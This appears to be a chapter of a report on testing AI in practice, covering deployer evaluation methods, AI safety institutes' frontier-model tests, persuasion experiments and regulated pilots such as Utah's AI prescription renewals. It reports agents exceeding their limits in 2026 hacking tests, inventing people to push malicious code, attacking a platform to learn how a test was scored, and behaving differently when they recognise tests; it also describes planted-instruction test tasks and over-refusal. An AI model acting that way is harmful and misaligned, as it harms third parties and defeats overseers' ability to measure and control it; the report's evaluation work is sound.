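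Holmes and colleagues use the example of an invented rail operator with 1,000 employees that is hiring train controllers. It wants to buy software that ranks the applicants and a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. The concerns and constructs in the table below come from Holmes and colleagues. The last column combines evidence they list with some further examples.

| Concern | Construct | What evaluators could observe |
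|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Time per shortlist, including corrections |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the summary before the application |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to justify an override, and whether anyone records it |
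| Who benefits, and who bears new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for different groups of applicants |

The evaluators also describe "linking mechanisms", the routes by which the system could cause an outcome. For example, a hurried recruiter may accept the top names without reading further, and the software may have ranked people without considering how they handle disruption on the railway. If so, the operator could end up with controllers who are poor in a crisis, even though the software ranked applicants as its makers intended. The evaluators put all this in a "context brief", along with what they don't yet know.

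A construct still needs a good measure. Few overrides could mean that recruiters trust the ranking too much, or simply that the ranking is good. To tell these apart, evaluators could plant some rankings that they know to be wrong and calculate

over-reliance rate = wrong rankings accepted / wrong rankings shown

If recruiters accept 12 of 20 wrong rankings, the over-reliance rate is 60 per cent. The evaluators would also need to count how often recruiters reject good rankings, because a recruiter who rejected every ranking would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

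In the CIRCLE framework, Schwartz and colleagues make context specification the first of six stages. The others are planning the test, running it, analysing the data, explaining the findings to those who must act on them, and monitoring the system in use. Each stage produces a document for the next, so a reader can trace a final figure back to the concern behind it. Schwartz and colleagues also suggest recruiting people who don't use AI, since testing only enthusiasts would provide little information about everybody else.

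*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, works through the planning stage for an invented high school. Students take a grammar quiz from a chatbot. The evaluators have the students' answers, the chatbot's feedback and all the messages, and look at whether students challenge the chatbot when it marks a correct answer as incorrect. In a one-day red-teaming workshop, teachers, students and others would try to get the chatbot to do all the work, with requests such as "Write all my quiz questions for tomorrow so I don't have to".

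Briggs and colleagues turn such observations into yes-or-no criteria so that evaluators can add up results from many classrooms. One criterion is whether the student asked the chatbot if their answers were correct. A yes is hard to interpret by itself, because the student may be sensibly checking a doubtful answer or may have stopped thinking independently. Evaluators would have to consider it together with other criteria, such as whether the student accepted wrong feedback.

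The rail operator and the school are both hypothetical, so they show that the method can produce a plausible plan but not that the plan leads to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues say the next step is to try the method in real organisations, with limits on time, staff and money.

### Can anyone compare the results?

The hospital's score for eight medical facts cannot be meaningfully compared with the bank's percentage of requirements met. Even two hospitals might test different facts, so a health ministry could not use their results to choose a supplier. For this reason, several participants in the Singapore pilot wanted common standards. Ideally, two testers would reach the same result on the same system.

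One reply is that a deployer rarely needs to compare itself with other organisations. It has to choose between the application, an alternative product and its current way of working, and it can put all three through the same test. This answers the objection for the hospital, but not for a ministry or regulator that oversees many hospitals.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that organisations could measure the same things in the same way while adapting the test scenarios to each site. Schwartz and Waters propose a shared service called FRAME, based at Virginia State University. Thousands of people would use commercial systems for realistic tasks in its "testing sandbox", while scripts ran the same tasks automatically. A "metrics hub" would turn the records into indicators that organisations could compare, such as how often people give up on a system or have to redo its work. FRAME is still a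 plan, so there is no evidence yet that its indicators predict what happens in a particular workplace.

Two tests can use the same name for different measures. The AI Verify Foundation points out that "faithfulness" can mean either that a source supports everything in the answer or that the source doesn't contradict it. If a museum's website gives only its opening hours, a chatbot that adds "parking is free" fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

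NIST has also been working on a general standard for testing AI. Its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* was open for comment until September 2025, and the standard was still at the outline stage in August 2026. According to NIST, the standard will provide a framework based on requirements that each organisation defines for itself. It may therefore make test reports easier to understand without making their scores comparable.

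### Who chooses the test?

A deployer that has already spent money on an application has a reason to choose tests the application will pass. In the pilot, the deployers defined the risks, and nobody published the scores. An outside tester offers some protection against this, but a testing firm that depends on its client for future work may hesitate to insist on a test the client would rather avoid.

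Deployers have to be involved because they know things that outsiders don't. The hospital's doctors knew which eight facts mattered, and a general test of summaries would have missed some of them. An organisation is less likely to make convenient choices if users and people affected by the system also help choose which risks to test, as in context specification, and if it records its thresholds before testing. Publishing the method, even without the scores, would let outsiders judge whether the test was demanding.

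Some testers in the pilot wanted an accreditation scheme for firms like theirs. It could exclude incompetent testers, but it would also protect established firms from new competitors. Accreditation alone would not stop a client from asking a competent tester to test the wrong thing.

### The burden on small organisations

A town council is unlikely to have 620 hours to test an email tool. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may be unable to use their method alone, since it takes specialists from several fields and careful work with human participants. Holmes and colleagues add that it relies on process maps, incident logs and other documents that are often missing or out of date.

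The hospital's 30 hours show that a narrow test can take much less time, although the hospital had medical experts on its staff and help from a specialist firm. Resaro advises matching the amount of testing to the risk, so a council's tool for drafting newsletters may need only a short check. IMDA is adding the Starter Kit's tests to Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing software. This saves organisations programming, but they still have to decide what a good answer looks like. Small bodies that use the same product for the same purpose could also share a test. For example, ten councils with similar housing chatbots could pool their questions and experts, then each add a few cases for local rules.

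### Guidance that turns into a checklist

Marks has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments and has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. Auditors want evidence and executives want simple results, so the questions become a checklist. He expects the same pressure on TEVV-Athlon. An organisation could fill in all four stages and then announce that its system had "passed TEVV", although the framework has no pass mark.

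His remedy is to ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results and what it didn't test. The questions are also useful for bought products, because a supplier's high scores may come from a use unlike the buyer's. But an organisation can answer them by rote, so they help only if somebody with the power to delay or cancel the project reads the answers.

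A checklist is still better than no test, especially for a small body that would otherwise rely on the supplier's claims. The Starter Kit's list of five risks could prompt a council to check for data leaks when it would never have thought to do so. This objection also conflicts with the demand for comparable results. A standard that prescribes the tests more closely makes two organisations' scores easier to compare, but it also makes it easier for both to run the tests without asking whether they suit the use.

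## How do the AI safety and security institutes test frontier models?

Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit in November 2023, and the United States set up the body now called CAISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says AISI focuses on the most advanced systems to avoid being "caught off guard" by rapid progress.

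The institutes formed an international network in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Questions, puzzles and simulated networks

AISI's cheapest tests are sets of written questions on dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons or hacking. Experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a correct answer must contain, and a separate language model uses it to score the answers. An answer that covers three of five equally weighted points scores 60 per cent. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff check the automatic scores against those of human experts. A high score is good evidence that a model knows the material, but weak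 evidence that a person could use its answers to do harm. AISI therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Other tests involve agents, which are language models connected to software tools so they can act over many steps. In a "capture the flag" test, the agent gets instructions, some files and the ability to run commands, and has to find a short piece of text (the flag) hidden in a computer system. Scoring is automatic because the agent either submits the right text or doesn't. A success proves that the model can do at least this much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its abilities.

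A model's failure on a test proves less than a success, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. AISI therefore tries to get the best performance it can, for instance by rewording the instructions, giving the model extra training or getting round its safeguards. It does this on separate tasks from the ones it scores, to avoid tuning the model to the test.

AISI later moved from these puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and rarely included the monitoring that defenders use. An agent that finds a flag by trying thousands of passwords might set off an alarm on a real network.

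Expert red teamers also question models, either working through the steps of a particular crime or pursuing a broad goal such as "make a lot of money". They usually test each scenario only once, so luck may affect the result. Researchers also compare people who have AI with people who have only existing tools, as in the biology trial with novices.

AISI's 2024 plan was to run automated tests first, which takes a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of work tailored to the model and then, if concerns remained, to several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps a study with human participants. This order saves time before a release, but if the automated tests miss a danger, nobody will run the more thorough ones. AISI calls it an open question how well the automated tests predict the results of the slower ones.

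### Agents in nine languages

The institutes also run joint tests to develop common methods. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot on a single model that the United States, Britain and Singapore led before the network's first meeting. The next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

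A larger exercise in 2025 tested agents. It involved every member of the network except the United States, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

To test agents on fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group contained a hidden risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them included a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or messages.

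Human annotators judged the agents' behaviour. The larger of the two models passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, with a range of 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller one passed 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35. English had a slight advantage overall, but only with the larger model.

These figures measure more than safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request, and in the tasks with a hidden risk it failed if it couldn't operate the tools. Some of the simulated tools were faulty. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which could make the tool fail.

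The samples were also small. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Each model also attempted each task only once.

Two other language models judged the same behaviour as the human annotators. One disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both models classified the request as harmless. Testers who relied on these models as judges could easily have mistaken grading errors for differences between languages.

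### What changed when the set-up changed

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models, labelled E and F, on two existing sets of capture-the-flag tasks. InterCode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder ones designed for professionals. The agents normally had ten attempts at each task. The testers changed one part of the set-up at a time, with these results.

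| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks (Cybench instead of InterCode) | Success fell from 67.5 to 10.5 per cent for model E and from 56.5 to 8.2 per cent for model F |
| Two other versions of the instructions | On InterCode, model E fell to 62.0 and 62.8 per cent and model F to 55.6 and 50.8 per cent; the overall effect was not statistically significant |
| Higher "temperature", which makes the choice of words more random | Between the lowest and highest settings, model E's InterCode score fell by about 39 per cent of its value; model F showed no clear effect |
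| Twice as much text allowed per attempt | Almost no change |
| One of the main tools removed | Slightly lower scores, though the agents usually found another way to do the same thing |

Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most settings mattered so little. But model E's drop at high temperature is large enough to change a conclusion about how dangerous the model is, so two institutes would need to use the same setting before comparing their results.

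They would also have to agree on how to count repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on single attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The single-attempt rate is more useful to a company that wants reliable help, while the ten-attempt rate is more useful to a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying. The choice affects results in practice because models E and F each had both successes and failures on about half of the InterCode tasks (49 per cent for E and 57 per cent for F).

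Some failures were the testers' fault. One task told the agent to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for signs of technical faults flagged 40 per cent of model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of model E's. Agents could often work round such faults, so the faults didn't cause all of these failures. In a test of dangerous abilities, a broken task can make a model look safer than it is.

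### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

AISI has also studied how AI affects people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by AISI and the University of Oxford with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with someone who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

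The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political subject. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved participants' opinions than the control conversation did.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation and rewards | Shift in points |
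|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 |
| Leading competitive debaters | 56 | Choice of topics, eight hours of paid research and the same prizes | 8.3 |
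| Debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

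The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the volume of its claims, and volume helps in a typed conversation. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The canvassers might do much better on a doorstep, where an AI can't deliver 300 words in a second.

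The fourth experiment used real money and included 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. These donations are stronger evidence than the questionnaires in ARIA, which asked people what they intended to do. Still, giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than agreeing to a monthly donation.

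In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. People in the charity experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. A test that ended with the conversation would have greatly overstated the lasting effect.

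### Tests that reached real people

Agents can also affect people who have not agreed to take part in a test. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to other systems, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. In July 2026, however, AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

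According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

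Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

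AISI found several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Agents also went beyond their limits in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

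AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, reassessed how it designs tests and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access.

Companies had similar incidents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

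### Models that recognise a test

Tighter controls make a test safer but may also make it easier for the model to recognise. Bengio and colleagues warn that when models recognise tests, testers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

Seah and colleagues found that the larger model seemed aware of being in a simulation in at least two of the 156 English tasks on fraud and leaks (about 1 per cent), and the smaller model in at least five (about 3 per cent). The true numbers may be higher, because an agent can suspect a test without writing anything about it. The figures also come from 2025, and newer models may be better at noticing.

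A model that recognises it is being tested can look safer than it is. If a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers would measure a rate of 5 per cent. Recognition can also make a model look less safe than it is. One agent in the 2025 exercise invented a person and applied for a US Social Security number in that name, while remarking that this was a simulation. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real.

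A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. AISI says its own evidence on what the agents believed in July is mixed.

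AISI (2026) and Anthropic have each investigated why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because the models had realised they were being evaluated. Better scores alone can't settle this, because they would be expected in either case.

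### Why models come before deployments

In the July tests, AISI used versions of the models that the public cannot buy, with their misuse filters switched off. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, but it shows little about the safety of a particular product. The institutes also test safeguards and sometimes study people, but most of their work still concerns models rather than the organisations that use them.

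One reason is that before a model's release there are no customers to observe, and a developer can still fix a fault before thousands of applications depend on the model. Another is that agreements with developers don't give an institute access to a hospital's patients or a bank's customers. AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American scheme for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary.

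AISI also chose to focus on the risks that could do the most harm, particularly those where a government has special knowledge, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It would be irresponsible to wait for evidence from real use to decide whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. If so, AISI has a reason to start testing during development, even further from real use.

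Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent testing has become too focused on frontier models and catastrophes. They point out that the same model may screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and that perhaps only the first use needs an independent test. They would limit every finding to the version, users and purpose that the evaluators examined. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from wider testing, but their point about the two offices still holds, because a model's score on hacking tasks can't show whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly.

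The institutes accept part of this argument. AISI reports that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but have not settled how to do it. The network published its first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026.

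## How do regulators and public services test AI on real users?

Tests of AI on patients, passengers and citizens need rules about consent, supervision and when to stop, because people may act on the AI's mistakes. A patient who gets the wrong medicine may well take it, while someone who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot in NIST's ARIA tests doesn't have to cook it. Tests on real users also share the usual weakness of operational tests, which is that the testers often don't know what would have happened without the AI.

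### European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. It gives companies two ways to test such a system before selling it. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests the system under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan. In real-world testing, which can happen inside or outside a sandbox, people use the system or are subject to its decisions in ordinary surroundings. The Act exempts most research done before a product goes on sale, but not real-world tests, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

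A company that wants to test outside a sandbox needs approval from a national authority and must register the test. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test has no negative effect on anyone and they delete the data afterwards.

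These protections can distort the results unless testers plan for them. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants, an error rate of 5 per cent. If 30 of those 50 withdraw in annoyance and the company drops them from its analysis, it will count 20 errors among 970 people, or about 2 per cent. Testers can avoid this by keeping an anonymous record of how many people withdrew and what had happened to them.

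The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year later than the Act first required.

The regulation also widened real-world testing. The new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests outside sandboxes for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as cars and aircraft. A state must adopt a framework for the tests before allowing them. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The European Commission's original proposal also included an EU-wide sandbox from 2028, according to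 a Council of the EU document.

### American agencies and their own AI

The US government's main testing rule covers the AI that federal agencies use. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice, and assess its likely effects. It then has to keep monitoring the system. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using systems that fell short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

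If a supplier won't let an agency see the model, the agency can test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt from the precautions if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them. The exemption makes sense because a pilot is often the only way to get realistic results, but the first members of the public to encounter a system may have less protection than those who come later.

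### A sandbox for medical software

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. Like Singapore's pilot, it was meant to improve testing methods as well as examine products. Each product raised a different problem for the regulator.

Philips supplied one of the first tools tested, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. A summary can be worded correctly in more than one way, so testers have to decide which differences count as errors. Lenus Health's software predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse, and its test examined how much explanation a doctor needs before acting on a prediction. AutoMedica's tool uses published clinical guidelines to answer questions, which should make it less likely to invent advice. Newton's Tree supplied a system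 that monitors other AI products in hospitals for signs that their accuracy is falling.

Companies in the Airlock could test their products in simulated settings as well as real ones. Simulation protects patients while basic questions about evidence are still open, but it can't show whether a tired doctor will notice a wrong summary. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved for sale.

### Civil servants try out assistants

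Governments have also tested assistants on their own websites and with their own staff. In late 2023 Britain's Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to use GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the government's website. Nearly 70 per cent found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. But the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site, and in a few cases the chatbot had made things up. Users, like ARIA's field testers, could be satisfied with a wrong answer because they didn't know it was wrong.

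In a larger trial, 20,000 civil servants had access to Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, for the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to about 13 working days over a 225-day working year. But the trial had no comparison group, and it relied on users' own estimates of the time saved. People are poor at judging how long a task would have taken by another method, and those who like a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves them.

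The Department for Business and Trade studied its own 1,000 Copilot licences more closely, watching some staff do set tasks with and without the assistant. Copilot users wrote reports and summaries faster and better, but analysed data in spreadsheets more slowly and less well. The department found no robust evidence that the time people said they saved had made them more productive. An average saving of 26 minutes can therefore include tasks that take longer with the assistant, and identifying those tasks requires a comparison with people working without it.

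### Refilling prescriptions in Utah

Utah allows companies to test AI on the public under relaxed rules. A state office can relax a rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. An agreement lasts up to a year and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the scheme's main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

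The first medical pilot involved Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The software covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but no controlled substances. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

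Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. When the software declined to renew and referred the patient for clinical reasons, doctors agreed 69 per cent of the time and otherwise found it overly cautious.

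The 97 per cent figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors approved, and had objected to 5 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only 86 per cent of the software's recommendations (0.91 × 0.95).

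Some disagreement is normal. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were doctors employed by Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, both doctors could approve the renewal without knowing that anything was missing. An independent doctor could test for this by interviewing a sample of the patients from scratch. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

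The state also tightened one of the conditions for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions. If there were ten equally common groups, the old rule would have allowed them all to advance after about 25 prescriptions each. With no errors in 25 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 1.2 per cent for 250 cases.

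About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated cases where doctors and the software disagreed as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team found weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most outcome measurements for later phases.

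### Acne treatment in three stages

On 5 October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which software starts a treatment instead of continuing one. Adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone from five angles. The software can choose only from a list of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin.

Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions loosens supervision in three stages. According to the company's plan, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a monthly sample of 10 per cent, plus every case with a side effect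 or a referral to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

If errors are independent and doctors recognise every one, the chance of seeing at least one error at each stage is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of prescriptions with an error and *n* is the number reviewed. In the table, the second stage covers the 400 patients after the first 100, assuming one prescription each. The figures for the third stage assume 1,000 prescriptions a month, so doctors sample 100.

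| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of seeing an error if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong | Highest likely error rate if doctors find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| Second | 400 | over 99.9% | 98% | 33% | 0.75% |
| Third, each month | 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% | 3% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose software that is wrong one time in 20, but it could easily miss an error that affects one patient in 100. If the second stage includes 500 new patients, as some accounts suggest, finding no errors would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.6 per cent.

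The third stage has the weakest review and potentially the most patients. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, 9,000 prescriptions over nine months would include about nine errors, and the random sample would catch one of them on average. Reviewing every reported side effect should help with errors that patients notice, but it won't help much when the software mistakes another skin disease for acne and the patient stops using the cream without reporting a problem.

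To reach the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A sample of 100 is small for such a decision. Software that doctors agree with 93 per cent of the time in the long run would have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and software with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would have only a 62 per cent chance. The requirement for no serious adverse events is a weaker test still. A treatment that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of harming none of the first 100, and a 61 per cent chance of harming none of the first 500.

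KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. The company says doctors' agreement with its recommendations in real cases is above 96 per cent. Testers could use that many cases to measure much rarer errors than the first two stages can, if the cases resemble the patients in Utah. The live stages are better suited to finding problems with blurred photographs, misunderstood questions and patients who use the treatment wrongly.

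Agreement with doctors also doesn't show that patients' acne was cured. Patients tend to seek help when their skin is at its worst, so many would improve somewhat over the following weeks without treatment. Like ARIA's field testing, the published plan has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have with an ordinary appointment or a cream from the supermarket.

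### Monitoring after release

The third stage of the acne pilot amounts to monitoring, the collection of evidence about a product already in use. Monitoring can detect harms too rare for any trial and changes that no test before release could have included. For example, Doctronic's monthly reports list how many renewals the software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, what users complained about, and excerpts from randomly chosen cases, as required by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

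Some harms never get into such reports. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who feels ill may go to another doctor and never tell the company. A low count could therefore mean that the software is safe or that harms went unreported. The company also writes the reports itself. The state says that it verifies the key figures and that the law requires it to audit participants, which is a safeguard if the auditors can see the original records.

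Leaving out patients who stop using the software would also distort the results. Fadul says that patients whose acne improves keep using it, while those without good results move to one of the company's clinicians. This is sensible care, but it means the company has to count everyone who started in order to measure the software's success. If 60 of 100 patients improved and the other 40 moved to a clinician, a report on only the remaining users would show a success rate of 100% rather than 60%.

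The software changes too. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious. If it does, the 91 per cent agreement rate will describe an earlier version, and the new one may approve some renewals that it should have refused. Averages over a long period can hide such a change. If an old version made one serious error per 1,000 cases in 200,000 cases, and a new version makes three per 1,000 in its first 20,000, the combined rate is

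(200 + 60) / 220 = 1.18 per 1,000

The average has risen by less than a fifth, although the software now in use is three times as bad. Reporting each version's results separately would reveal the decline. Continuing to use the old version for a randomly chosen share of cases would also reveal it, and would create the comparison group that most monitoring lacks.

### What driverless car data can support

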